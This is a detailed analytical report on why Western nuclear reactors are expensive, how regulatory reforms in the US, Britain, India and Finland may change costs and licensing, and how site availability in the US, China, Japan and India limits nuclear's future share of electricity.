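Supporters of new reactors say that Vogtle, Flamanville and Olkiluoto were expensive because they were first. Each used a new design, and the companies involved had started hardly any reactors for decades. They had lost suppliers and skilled workers and had to train new ones at the project's expense. That expense won't recur for the next reactors. Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* calls it an extraordinary claim that people get worse at building reactors with practice, since there is little sign of this in any other complex work. The learning within French reactor types supports this view, as do the costs in South Korea and China.

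The first-of-a-kind explanation fits Hinkley Point C less well. Its reactors are the fifth and sixth of the European design used at Olkiluoto and Flamanville, and Chinese builders had finished two at Taishan before Hinkley was far advanced. Sizewell C will copy Hinkley and have the seventh and eighth reactors. Its official estimate is about $17,000–20,000 per kW, compared with Hinkley's latest figure of $18,000. Unless inflation between the two estimates hides a saving, the British government expects little or no benefit from repetition. The Public Accounts Committee thinks even the Sizewell estimate is highly likely to rise.

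The government's more realistic budgeting probably explains part of why Sizewell's estimate is higher. Early estimates for Hinkley were far too low, and a realistic budget for a cheaper plant could easily exceed an unrealistic one for a more expensive plant. But the comparison here uses Hinkley's latest figure, which already includes most of its cost increases, and this weakens the explanation.

Toke, in *Why nuclear power plant are so expensive, especially in the West*, expects costs to keep rising because of the Baumol effect. When factory workers become more productive, their wages rise, and employers in other trades have to raise pay too, even where productivity hasn't improved. Building a reactor takes a lot of skilled labour on site, so its cost should rise with wages, while solar panels are made in factories and get cheaper. Toke thinks small reactors will have the same problem, because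 few companies will build more than one state-funded demonstration plant.

Rising wages explain only part of the growth in construction costs. Wage growth of 2% a year would slightly more than double costs in 40 years, which could account for the French increase but not for a tenfold rise in the United States. Other problems also raised costs there, and some of them may be reversible.

How much cheaper Western reactors could become depends on whether ordinary learning is the only source of savings. If costs start at Vogtle's $11,000 per kW and the learning rate is 10%, the tenth reactor would cost about $7,800 per kW, and reaching the IEA's $4,500 would take about 360 reactors. The IEA's figure therefore relies on a large one-off fall in costs as the industry recovers lost skills, in addition to ordinary learning. Such a fall is plausible, since Korean reactors cost well under half as much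 as Vogtle, but wages and working practices differ too much to assume that American builders could fully match Korean costs. For a well-run series, $6,000 to $9,000 per kW seems a fairer expectation.

Recent deals suggest that buyers don't expect construction costs to fall to the low figure soon. The framework between the United States and South Korea for eight large reactors sets a ceiling of about $12,000 per kW. The ceiling may include interest, but it is close to what Vogtle cost.

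Almost 295 GW of the American goal is not covered by any project. Building it would cost $1.3 trillion before interest at $4,500 per kW, or about $55 billion a year, and $3.2 trillion at $11,000 per kW, or $135 billion a year. World Nuclear News reports that global nuclear investment rises to just over $100 billion a year in the IEA's 2025 Stated Policies scenario. Chinese plans depend much less on which cost estimate is right, because China can already build at a price it finds acceptable and only has to keep costs from rising.

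It will take years to learn whether Western builders can save money by repeating a design. Sizewell C, the clearest test, is due to be fully operational in 2039. In the IEA's most favourable case for small reactors, Western builders cut costs to $4,500 per kW by 2040.

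## Safety regulation and licensing

Many supporters of nuclear power blame safety rules for the high cost of Western reactors, and several governments are now rewriting those rules. How much the changes affect fission's share depends on how much of the cost comes from regulation, which is hard to measure because a rule can make a reactor more expensive in ways that look like poor management.

### How regulation adds time and cost

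Waiting for a licence delays a reactor but adds little to its cost, because developers spend most of their money after construction starts. If a developer has spent 5% of the plant's cost before getting a licence and pays 7% a year for capital, two more years of review add about 0.7% to the total. If a regulator stops work for two years when the developer has spent half the money, interest adds about 7%, and the developer also has to pay idle workers.

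New rules can interrupt construction. At the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, 51 American reactors were under construction, and their builders faced delays and retrofits, according to *Why the Great Nuclear Bandwagon Crashed and Burned*, a marketing page. In 2009 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, began requiring designers of new plants to assess what would happen if a large aircraft hit the plant. Westinghouse had to redesign the outer building of the reactor it was about to build at Vogtle. The NRC has since given the rule a conditional expiry date, calling it duplicative and outdated.

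Regulators also require safety equipment, such as backup cooling, and proof that each part is sound. The maker of a safety-related valve, for example, has to document the valve's materials, welds and tests. Few companies keep up their certification for such a small market, so parts are expensive and often late.

Investors must also consider the risk that a government won't let them run the plant. Austria finished a reactor at Zwentendorf, but in 1978 its voters refused to let it start. If investors want an extra percentage point of return for this risk, nuclear electricity costs about 10% more, based on the Jain Family Institute's estimate of how the cost of capital affects total cost.

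### Regulation in the published projections

Most published projections have no figure for regulation that a reader could change. Their assumptions about it sit inside other inputs.

| Projection | Where the regulatory assumption sits |
|---|---|
| IAEA low case | Few new laws or policies; experts' judgement of each project |
| IAEA high case | National plans go ahead if technically feasible |
| IEA scenarios | Construction cost, cost of capital, public acceptance and limits on how fast the industry can expand |
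| World Nuclear Association total | Regulators license every planned reactor and let old ones run for up to 80 years |
| Status Report projection to 2030 | Reactors close after 40 years unless a regulator has already approved more |

A forecaster who expects easier licensing therefore has to guess which inputs it would change. In one simple case, every reactor comes online two years earlier. World capacity grows by 35 GW a year in the 2040s in the IAEA's 2026 high case, so this would add 70 GW by 2050 and raise nuclear's share of the world's electricity by about 0.8 percentage points. The real gain would be smaller, since much of that growth is in China, where licensing isn't the main constraint.

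### The dispute over low doses of radiation

Radiation rules in most countries rest on the linear no-threshold model. It assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is small enough to be harmless. With the usual estimate of the slope:

extra lifetime risk of fatal cancer ≈ 5% × dose in sieverts

The American limit for a member of the public is 1 millisievert (mSv) a year, about a third of what people there receive from natural sources. By this formula, a year at the limit adds a risk of 1 in 20,000. The model also lets regulators add up tiny doses. If a million people each receive 0.01 mSv, it predicts half a death among them.

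The evidence is strong at high doses. At low doses, researchers struggle to tell radiation's effects from other causes of cancer, according to Pappas (2026) in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*. About one person in five dies of cancer anyway, and by the formula a dose of 10 mSv adds 0.05 percentage points to that risk. A study would need roughly 10 million exposed people and 10 million others to detect the increase reliably, and a small difference in smoking between the groups would hide it.

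Critics of the linear no-threshold model argue that cells repair most damage from low doses, and they point to places with high natural radiation, such as parts of Kerala in India, where researchers have found no clear excess of cancer. But in 2023 the INWORKS study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that cancer deaths rose with dose, although most workers had received little. The NRC turned down three petitions to abandon the model in 2021. The evidence favours some risk at a few tens of millisieverts. Below that, the model is mostly a cautious assumption.

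### "As low as reasonably achievable"

Operators must keep radiation doses below a legal limit and also "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), on the assumption that every dose carries some risk. Some critics, including the engineer Jack Devanney, argue that ALARA sets no limit on how much protection regulators can require. If reactors became cheaper, they say, owners could afford more protection and regulators could demand it, so nuclear power would never undercut its rivals.

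American practice has been less open-ended. A 1975 rule on routine releases from reactors required designers to add equipment as long as it cost less than $1,000 for each person-rem it prevented (a person-rem is 0.01 sieverts received by one person). Under the formula above, this comes to $2 million per death avoided, or about $12 million in today's money, which is near the values American agencies commonly use for other safety spending. The most expensive safety features, such as the containment building and emergency cooling, come from rules about accidents, so they would remain without ALARA.

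President Trump told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in May 2025 to adopt "science-based radiation limits". The NRC's proposed rule would drop the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) but keep the dose limits, and would require more protection as a worker's dose approaches the limit. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects no major changes at existing large reactors but thinks developers of small ones could move faster with clearer requirements. In late August the NRC was still preparing the change (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*).

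The health effect depends on whether doses rise towards the limits. A worker may legally receive 50 mSv a year, which over 40 years would add up to 2 sieverts and, by the formula, roughly a 10% extra risk of fatal cancer. Actual doses are far lower, partly because of ALARA. The NRC says the limits are well below levels associated with health effects and relies on the remaining rules and industry practice. Fission's share is likely to change little either way, because Nieh's own expectation implies that ALARA adds little to the cost of running a large reactor.

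### Lang's estimate of lost potential

*Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017), a working paper from the Australian National University, is the most ambitious attempt to quantify what nuclear power lost. It uses the construction costs that Lovering and colleagues collected for seven countries. Lang plotted overnight cost against the world's cumulative nuclear capacity on logarithmic scales, then fitted one straight line to each country's early reactors and another to its later ones. A line with slope b gives a learning rate of 1 − 2^b.

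The lines for the United States change direction at 32 GW of world capacity, reached in about 1967. Lang set the break at 64 GW for Canada, France and West Germany, and at 100 GW for the Asian countries. The table gives learning rates for each doubling of world capacity and of each country's own capacity.

| Country | Before, world | Before, own | After, world | After, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
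| United States | 23% | 24% | −94% | −102% |
| Canada | 27% | 19% | −23% | −20% |
| France | 34% | 28% | −28% | −10% |
| West Germany | 28% | 16% | −82% | −62% |
| Japan | 35% | 23% | −56% | −35% |
| India | 7% | 2% | −54% | −8% |
| South Korea | – | – | 33% | 12% |

Lang then asked what would have happened by 2015 if the early trends had continued. In the "linear" scenario, builders keep completing 30 GW a year, the average for 1984–1986. In the "accelerating" scenario, construction starts follow a curve fitted to data from 1960–1976.

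| | Actual 2015 | Linear | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 383 GW | 1,096 GW | 2,366 GW |
| Share of electricity | about 11% | about 31% | 66% |
| US overnight cost per kW, 2010 dollars | $3,881 | $246 | $177 |
| Extra generation since the trend broke | – | 69,000 TWh | 186,000 TWh |
| Deaths avoided by replacing fossil fuels | – | 4.2 million | 9.5 million |

Lang doesn't give a share for the linear scenario, but readers can calculate it from the capacity by assuming that reactors run equally often in each scenario. In every country except India, reactors in the two scenarios would have cost 2% to 10% of their actual cost.

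These costs are not credible. In the accelerating scenario, a French reactor costs $89 per kW. The raw steel and concrete in a reactor cost roughly half that, excluding labour and the turbine. A coal plant, which has much the same turbine and generator but no reactor, costs well over $1,000 per kW.

The early learning rates also include gains that builders could make only once. American reactors grew from 60 MW at Shippingport in 1957 to more than 600 MW at Oyster Creek a decade later. This increase in size alone would cut the cost per kilowatt by 60%, under the engineering rule that a plant's total cost rises with its size to the power of 0.6. Some of the cheapest reactors in the early trend were also the fixed-price plants on which General Electric and Westinghouse lost money.

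South Korea is Lang's main evidence that rapid learning is still possible, but the 33% learning rate comes from measuring Korean costs against world capacity. That capacity doubled only about twice while South Korea's programme grew from nothing to one of the world's largest. Measured against its own experience, South Korea's learning rate is 12%, which is good but would not make reactors ten times cheaper.

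The capacity figures have problems too. Lang's curve implies construction starts of about 106 GW a year by 2015, while even the World Nuclear Association's total needs only about 65 GW a year in the late 2040s. Lang also keeps electricity demand at its historical level, so the extra reactors have to replace all the world's coal power and 76% of its gas power. Lang acknowledges that this is unlikely and suggests that cheaper electricity would have increased demand. In that case, fission's share would have been below 66%.

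Most importantly for forecasts, the calculation can't show that regulation caused the break in the trend, because it measures the combined effect of everything that changed, including slower growth in demand. Lang says the causes are outside the paper's scope, but suggests that public fear, the protest movement and the political response to them were probably the root causes.

### How much of the cost increase regulation explains

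Something specific to nuclear power raised the cost of reactors in the United States. Lang notes that the real cost of American reactors rose about sevenfold between those begun in 1968 and those begun in 1978, while the cost of coal plants less than doubled, even with new pollution controls. General problems such as expensive labour can therefore explain only part of the increase. The early date of the reversal in costs doesn't rule out regulation as a cause, because Lang dates reactors by when construction began, and a reactor begun in 1968 was still unfinished when many of the new rules of the 1970s arrived.

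More recent evidence comes from Hinkley Point C in England, where EDF says British rules required 7,000 changes to the French design, adding 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. But the same design cost about four times its early estimate in both France and Finland, where British rules didn't apply.

Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed much of the increase in American costs to "soft" costs such as supervision. Regulation causes some of these costs, because inspections and paperwork require supervisors, and a crew waiting for approval counts as unproductive. The increase therefore cannot be divided neatly between regulators and managers. But missing drawings and late deliveries probably explain more of the very low productivity on recent projects than any safety rule does.

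Weak demand held back the last round of American reactor projects more than licensing did. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed 14 of the large reactors that companies proposed from 2007 onward, but the companies never started building ten of those 14, because gas had become cheap and electricity use had stopped growing.

Comparing countries helps to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of how regulators apply them. Regulators around the world use ALARA, including in France and South Korea, so it can't explain why costs rose so much more in the United States. In France, one state utility ordered long series of standard reactors and dealt with one regulator. American utilities ordered many different designs, and opponents could challenge each plant in trial-like hearings. France still had a learning rate of −10% against its own capacity, so steady rules slowed the rise in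 costs but didn't stop it.

South Korea built reactors more cheaply, with standard designs, a single utility and continuous construction. Some of its savings may also have come from weak safety checks. In 2012 and 2013 investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts, and operators had to shut down several reactors while they replaced the parts.

Regulation probably contributes substantially to high Western costs, mainly through changes during construction and the way regulators check the work. If reform cut Vogtle's overnight cost of around $11,000 per kW by a fifth, it would still be about $8,800, nearly double the $4,500 the IEA projects for Western reactors by 2040.

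### American reforms since 2024

Congress began the current round of reform with the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024. The Congressional Research Service (2026) says the act aims to make licensing and regulation more efficient. President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. POWER Magazine reports that the order requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide within 18 months whether to allow a new reactor to be built and run, and within 12 months whether an old one can keep running. The order also gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the new rules should balance safety against the economic and security benefits of nuclear power.

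Several of the changes are now final. In March 2026 the NRC completed Part 53, a licensing route for advanced reactors, more than a year before its legal deadline (American Nuclear Society, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*). The NRC's rule on mandatory hearings, which it must hold even when nobody objects to a project, took effect in May (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process*, 2026).

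The October rule on contested hearings could save more time. These hearings often took years, partly because they were held up until the NRC's staff finished the technical review. They will now start as soon as the NRC admits an objection, and most should end within about a year (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026)). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* will also let companies that have built a demonstration reactor for the Energy Department or the War Department use that department's approval when they apply for a commercial licence.

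In November the NRC narrowed the work of its independent committee of safety experts to novel designs and other significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This should speed licensing most when a company repeats a design the committee already knows.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) main rewrite of its regulations is running late. In March, the NRC said it was on target to meet the 23 November 2026 deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). Its timetable, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, then scheduled the central proposal, on reactor licensing, for 20 April, but the 553-page document came out around the start of July (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). The NRC had planned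 another proposal, on licensing and oversight, for early June but published it in September. Comments on that proposal closed on 9 November, according to PRIA's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*, a machine-written summary. That left only two weeks to answer comments and finish the rule, so the NRC almost certainly missed the deadline for part of the programme.

On 3 December Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a law on infrastructure permits (White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026)). Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement in Support of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* lists the law's four nuclear measures, which cover licensing hearings, uranium enrichment, pay for NRC staff and public disclosure of the Energy Department's reactor approvals.

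The 18-month deadline was set by a presidential order, which a later president could reverse, as Nucleation Capital's *Strengthening American Nuclear Energy Act of 2026* points out. It lists a bill that would write the deadline into law as still in committee. Democrats supported most of the licensing bills in July but said their support depended on protecting the NRC's independence, according to Daily Energy Insider's *House subcommittee advances six nuclear bills to streamline NRC licensing* (2026). Reactors for the 2040s will need licences under several more presidents, so a forecast should give more weight to changes that both parties have put into law.

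### Reforms in Britain, India and Finland

In Britain, a taskforce led by John Fingleton, a former head of the competition authority, made 47 recommendations in November 2025. It wanted one body to make the final decision when regulators overlap, and safety spending to be more proportionate to the risk. The government accepted the recommendations in principle, but some need new laws. The taskforce's best-known example of waste was about £700 million for protecting fish at Hinkley Point C. Couture and van de Wiel put the plant's cost at about £49 billion at current values. Fish protection is under 2% of that, so large savings would have to come from many such requirements.

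India's law of December 2025 deals mostly with political and legal risk. The previous liability law let operators reclaim accident costs from suppliers, which kept American and French companies from building reactors in India. The new law largely removes that risk and gives the nuclear regulator its own legal basis. It makes foreign projects possible, but India still has to find buyers willing to pay for them. Finland's government has proposed a law to ease licensing and expects it to take effect in 2027.

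### Results so far

NRC reviews have become faster. In December 2025, the NRC finished its safety review of TerraPower's first reactor, in Wyoming, after about 18 months. Its review of the Robinson plant in South Carolina took under 12 months. Faster reviews of old plants could affect fission's share sooner than any other part of the reforms, because those reactors are already built.

No company has yet built a power reactor from start to finish under the new rules, so there is no evidence that they make construction faster or cheaper. Vogtle's history also suggests that a licensing deadline can prevent only some of a project's delay. Its owners applied in 2008 and received their licence in 2012, so an 18-month review would have saved them more than two years. The project then ran seven years late for other reasons.

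### How an accident would change the forecasts

A serious accident could undo these reforms quickly. Three accidents have already changed policy well beyond the plants where they happened. After Three Mile Island, American regulators added requirements for plants already under construction. Italy closed its last reactor in 1990, partly in reaction to Chernobyl. After Fukushima, Japan required every reactor to meet stricter standards for earthquakes and tsunamis, and many of them are still idle.

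The agencies' main projections don't include another accident. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with one such accident for every 6,700. Today's fleet will add around 10,000 reactor-years by 2050, so at the historical rate, the chance of at least one more accident by then is 78%. If better designs and operation have cut the rate to a tenth of that, the chance is 14%. A larger fleet would raise both figures.

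By 2020, Fukushima had cut the world's nuclear output by about a tenth through its direct effects on Japan and Germany. A proportional loss of the same size would lower a nuclear share of 8% by 0.8 percentage points. An accident in China could have a much larger effect. If it led China to build no reactors beyond those now under construction, the World Nuclear Association's total for 2050 would fall by about 220 GW, or 2.5 percentage points of the world's electricity.

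## Where reactors can be built

A large nuclear plant needs about two square kilometres of stable ground, with few people nearby, a strong grid connection, plenty of cooling water and neighbours who will accept it. Published projections almost never model the availability of such sites. The IAEA's experts judge individual projects, most of which already have a site. But the IEA's model doesn't match reactors to places, and nobody has chosen a location for over 500 GW of the World Nuclear Association's total for 2050.

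### What a site needs

| Requirement | Usual test | Can engineers get around it? |
|---|---|---|
| Few people nearby | Radiation dose at the site's edge after an accident; population density around it | Partly, with a design that would release less |
| Stable ground | Survey of faults; strongest shaking the plant must survive | Shaking usually, a fault under the reactor rarely |
| Safety from floods | Worst plausible flood from rain, dam failure, storm or tsunami | Usually, with higher ground or barriers |
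| Cooling water | Enough flow in a drought, without overheating the river | Partly, with cooling towers |
| Grid connection | One reactor should be no more than about a tenth of the grid's capacity | Partly, with new lines or a smaller reactor |
| Consent | National law, and usually agreement from local and regional governments | No |

Engineers can design for most natural hazards at a price. The NRC's *General Site Suitability Criteria for Nuclear Power Stations* (2024), a guide for American developers, treats even the largest plausible flood as generally controllable through good design. An active fault is harder to deal with. In November 2024 Japan's regulator rejected Tsuruga 2, a reactor finished in 1987, because its owner could not rule out a fault beneath it.

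The amount of cooling water depends on the method. A 1 GW reactor gives off about 2 GW of waste heat. If it draws in river water and returns it 10°C warmer, it needs:

flow = 2,000 megajoules per second ÷ (4.19 megajoules per cubic metre per °C × 10°C) ≈ 48 cubic metres per second

A plant with cooling towers removes heat by evaporation and loses only about 0.7 cubic metres of water per second. Palo Verde, in the Arizona desert, cools three large reactors with treated sewage from Phoenix.

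### The American rule on population

Under the NRC's guide, the area around a large reactor should have no more than 500 people per square mile, averaged over any distance out to 20 miles. The limit applies when the NRC first approves the site and for about five years afterwards. It allows about 628,000 people within 20 miles but only 39,000 within five, so one town close to the plant can rule out a site even if the rest of the area is empty. Later population growth doesn't count against a licence renewal.

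Two other tests limit radiation doses. A person at the edge of the exclusion area, where the owner controls all activity, must not receive more than 250 millisieverts in any two hours after a serious accident. The same limit applies at the edge of a larger "low population zone" for as long as the radioactive cloud takes to pass. The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people must be at least a third farther from the reactor than the edge of that zone.

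The density figure is guidance, so the NRC can approve a site slightly above it that has other advantages, such as safer ground. Other countries could hardly adopt it. At 193 people per square kilometre, it is below the average density of every coastal province in mainland China and less than half India's average.

Small reactors contain less radioactive material, so their developers want to build closer to towns. In *Population-Related Siting Considerations for Advanced Reactors* (Doane, 2020), the NRC's staff recommended replacing the fixed 20 miles for such designs, and the commissioners agreed by two to one, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Since February 2024, a developer can instead calculate how far from the reactor a person would receive 10 millisieverts in the 30 days after an accident. The limit of 500 people per square mile then applies only out to twice that distance.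 If the calculated distance is one mile, the NRC checks a circle with a radius of two miles instead of 20. The smaller circle has a hundredth of the area and could contain up to about 6,300 people.

A separate rule still keeps reactors away from "very densely populated centers", regardless of the calculated dose. The Breakthrough Institute's *Advanced Nuclear Needs Modern Siting Regulations* argues that the NRC should further relax its density criteria for advanced reactors.

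The NRC has begun to loosen its rules on how far reactors must be from towns. For plants licensed under Part 53, the new route for advanced reactors, eCFR's *Siting Requirements* lets developers either keep the required distance or show that a site's benefits to society justify its risks. In July 2026 the NRC proposed the same option for other reactors, along with simpler site investigations for reactors that could do less harm. Patel reports that the NRC's chairman hoped to put a final version before the commissioners around the end of the year or early in 2027. The rule gives no number for how large the benefits must be, so a developer can't know in advance whether a site near a city would pass.

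### How much room American sites have

The most thorough count of American land is *Application of Spatial Data Modeling and Geographical Information Systems* (Mays, Belles and colleagues, 2012), which Oak Ridge National Laboratory prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body. The researchers divided the country into small cells and rejected those with any of ten problems:

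- too many people nearby
- strong earthquake shaking
- a nearby fault
- wetland or open water
- protected land
- steep slopes
- landslide risk
- a floodplain
- dangerous neighbours, such as airports
- too little river water

For a large reactor, they looked for rivers carrying at least 200,000 gallons a minute (12.6 cubic metres per second), allowing for dry periods. They joined neighbouring cells into sites of 500 acres for large reactors and 50 acres for small ones. Finally, they placed plants on the map according to how much water each river basin could supply.

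In one baseline case, 13% of the land in the continental United States suited a large reactor and 24% suited a small one, according to *Bird's-Eye View*, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's own account. The laboratory's *ORNL tool puts spotlight on nation's electricity generation capacity* (2012) gives a potential capacity of 515 GW for large reactors, over five times that of the present American fleet. Greentech Media reports only 201 GW for small reactors. This total is presumably lower because each small plant produces much less, even though more land suits them. The main calculation relied on rivers for cooling, and a separate test found more land that reactors could use if cooled with seawater.

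Later studies for the US Department of Energy looked at sites that already have power stations. In 2022 three national laboratories identified 157 retired and 237 operating coal plants as possible sites, according to Energy Central's *Could the Nation's Coal Plant Sites Help Drive a Clean Energy Transition?* They checked the sites for population, faults, floods and wetlands, and judged about 80% suitable for advanced reactors smaller than today's large ones. Building reactors there could raise US nuclear capacity from about 95 GW to over 350 GW, according to Galford (2022) in *DOE contemplates benefits of converting coal power plant sites to nuclear*.

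A coal site comes with a grid connection, water rights and a trained workforce. The laboratories estimated that reusing its equipment could cut a reactor's construction cost by 15% to 35%. The 35% figure depends on a reactor that runs hot enough to use the coal plant's steam equipment, and ordinary reactors don't. TerraPower's first reactor, in Wyoming, is next to a coal plant and will be an early test of how much a developer can save.

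The US Department of Energy's 2024 study found room at 41 existing nuclear sites for up to 60 GW of large reactors or 95 GW of 600 MW ones, according to Utility Dive. The department estimated at the time that the country would need about 200 GW of new nuclear capacity by 2050, so existing nuclear sites could hold less than half of it. The study found that coal sites could hold up to about 170 GW, far less than the 2022 study had found.

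These counts cover sites where a reactor could physically be built. They don't account for whether the owner wants one, the neighbours would object or anyone nearby needs the electricity. Oak Ridge left electricity demand and transmission lines for later work, and noted that the best sites are often far from customers. The totals overlap because a coal site can appear in both the land survey and the coal studies.

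Companies once planned to build 17 reactors, with a combined capacity of 24 GW, at 12 of the 41 nuclear sites. The department had very high confidence that those 12 sites were suitable, but the companies never built the reactors. A shortage of land has therefore not held back nuclear power in the United States.

### China's closed interior

China stopped approving reactors after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. It resumed approvals the following year, but only for new plants on the coast. Companies had already prepared three inland sites, at Taohuajiang in Hunan, Xianning in Hubei and Pengze in Jiangxi. All three are in the Yangtze basin, where an accident could contaminate drinking water for a very large population and a drought could leave reactors short of cooling water. Officials in a county across the river from Pengze openly opposed the plant there.

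China's plan for 2014 to 2020 called for new projects on the east coast but only feasibility studies inland, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China*. The policy still favours the coast. In April 2026 the country's nuclear industry association said China would promote coastal plants over the next five years. It expected 200 GW of capacity by 2040 (GMT8 Press, *China's nuclear power installed capacity will reach 110 million kilowatts by 2030*, 2026).

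China's coast probably has room for that. The US Energy Information Administration counted 36 reactors under construction at 19 Chinese sites in May (EIA, 2026). Including plants already running, China has about two dozen coastal sites. A completed site typically has six to eight reactors with a total capacity of 6 to 8 GW, so these sites could hold roughly 145 to 190 GW.

The World Nuclear Association expects China to have 335 GW of nuclear capacity by 2050, which would take 42 to 56 sites of 6 to 8 GW each. Fifty-six sites would average only one per 320 km of mainland coastline, but they would compete for space with cities, ports and fish farms. China's ban on inland reactors is therefore unlikely to slow its construction much before 2040, though it could afterwards. If the ban held China to 200 GW in 2050, nuclear's share of world electricity would be about 1.5 percentage points lower,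 based on the IAEA's 2025 projection of demand.

### Local consent in Japan and India

Japan has the sites and the reactors, but its utilities often lack permission to run them. By mid-2026 operators had restarted 15 reactors since Fukushima, and 18 others were still idle. By custom, utilities don't restart a reactor without the agreement of the prefecture's governor, although no law gives the governor a veto.

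Restarting a reactor in Japan can take years, even after the national regulator approves its design. The regulator approved the design of two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the country's largest plant, in 2017, then barred the plant from operating between 2021 and 2023 because of security failures. The governor of Niigata agreed to a restart in November 2025, and the first of the two reactors started up in January 2026. In 2021, a court blocked operation of Tokai 2, which has more than 900,000 people within 30 km, because local evacuation plans were inadequate.

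Japan's idle reactors have a combined capacity of about 18 GW. Running them all would add about 0.4 percentage points to fission's share of world electricity and would require no new sites.

In India the main problem is land. Jaitapur, on the coast south of Mumbai, is supposed to have six French reactors with a total capacity of 9.9 GW, a tenth of India's goal for 2047. Farmers and fishermen protested against it, and police shot and killed one protester in 2011. Construction has not begun. West Bengal's government rejected another large plant, at Haripur, also in 2011. The national government moved a project for six American reactors from Mithi Virdi in Gujarat across the country to Kovvada after local opposition. India's 2025 law makes it easier for private companies to invest in reactors, but the companies will still have to buy land from people who live on it.

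### Legal bans

Several governments have relaxed their restrictions on nuclear power. Sweden used to allow at most ten reactors, all at existing sites, and removed both limits in January 2024. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. In the United States, Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia ended their restrictions between 2016 and 2022, and Illinois lifted its ban on large reactors in January 2026. Italy's government approved a bill in 2025 to bring nuclear power back. Australia has kept its national ban, and the party that wanted to replace coal plants with reactors lost the 2025 election.

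Repealing restrictions on reactors would have a limited effect on fission's share of world electricity. Germany, Italy, Australia and Taiwan, where laws or policy have closed reactors or prevented new ones, together generate a little over 4% of the world's electricity. If all four got a fifth of their electricity from fission, which none could do quickly, fission's world share would rise by about 0.9 percentage points.

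### Warmer rivers and seas

Reactors lose output in hot weather because warm water cools the steam less effectively, and because regulators limit how much a plant may heat a river. At Golfech in southern France, EDF has to cut output when the Garonne reaches 28°C, and it shut down a reactor there during a heatwave in summer 2025. EDF says it has lost an average of 0.3% of its annual nuclear output to hot or low rivers since 2000, or about 1 TWh a year. Most of the losses occur in a few summer weeks. They would have been larger in 2022 if the French regulator had not temporarily relaxed the limits at five plants.

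Coastal plants have cooling problems too. One reactor at Millstone in Connecticut shut down for almost two weeks in August 2012 because the seawater was too warm for its safety limits. In August 2025 jellyfish blocked the water intakes at Gravelines, on France's north coast, and four reactors stopped.

In a 2021 study in *Nature Energy*, Ali Ahmad found that climate-related outages had increased from 0.2 per reactor per year in the 1990s to 1.5 in the 2010s. Ahmad projected that the world's reactors would lose 0.8% to 1.4% of their output in the middle of this century. That would lower a nuclear share of 8% by at most about 0.1 percentage points. Heat affects where companies build more than it affects output, since it favours the coast and makes cooling towers more attractive inland.

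### Small reactors near cities, factories and data centres

Small modular reactors (SMRs) can be built on more sites than large reactors because they fit on smaller plots, need less water and may qualify for the shorter population test. In the Energy Department's 2024 study, using 600 MW reactors instead of large ones raised the potential of existing nuclear sites by more than half, though 600 MW is twice the usual upper limit for an SMR.

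Small reactors also suit small grids. Kenya has a little over 3 GW of power plants, so under the rule that no reactor should exceed a tenth of a grid's capacity, its largest should be about 300 MW. But Kenya uses less than 0.1% of the world's electricity, so even a complete switch to fission there would hardly change fission's world share.

The case for building reactors near customers is weaker. Factories that need steam can benefit from a nearby reactor because heat is expensive to move. But large reactors can also supply heat to factories that are close enough, as China plans to do for a petrochemical complex at Xuwei. Electricity is easy to transmit, and a technology company can more easily put a data centre beside an existing nuclear plant than get approval for a reactor beside an existing data centre.

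In April 2026 the NRC proposed a simpler licensing route for microreactors, aimed at data centres, military bases and places without a grid (Acharya, 2026, *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing*). Microreactors could be useful to their owners without affecting the forecasts much, since a thousand of them at 10 MW each would supply about 0.1% of the world's electricity in 2050.

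So far, SMR developers have mostly chosen places already used to nuclear work. The first SMR that the NRC has approved for construction, a 300 MW unit for the Tennessee Valley Authority, will be at Oak Ridge, as Fletcher (2026) reports in *How The U.S. Is Removing Regulatory Hurdles To Increase Nuclear Power*. Ontario is building its first SMRs beside the large reactors at Darlington, and China's first commercial SMR is next to the Changjiang plant on Hainan. Neighbours there already know the industry, and the new reactors can share roads, guards and power lines.

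### Whether sites limit the world total

A world capacity of 600 GW would require hardly any new sites. According to the World Nuclear Association's figures, existing reactors and those under construction or planned total almost exactly 600 GW. If old reactors close, replacements can often use the same land.

Reaching 1,000 GW of nuclear capacity would require building every proposed project and about 100 GW more. Most of the proposals have at least a possible location, and American nuclear and coal sites could physically hold the rest. Siting could still reduce the total if China kept its interior closed to reactors or India failed to settle its land disputes, because neither country could use spare land in the United States.

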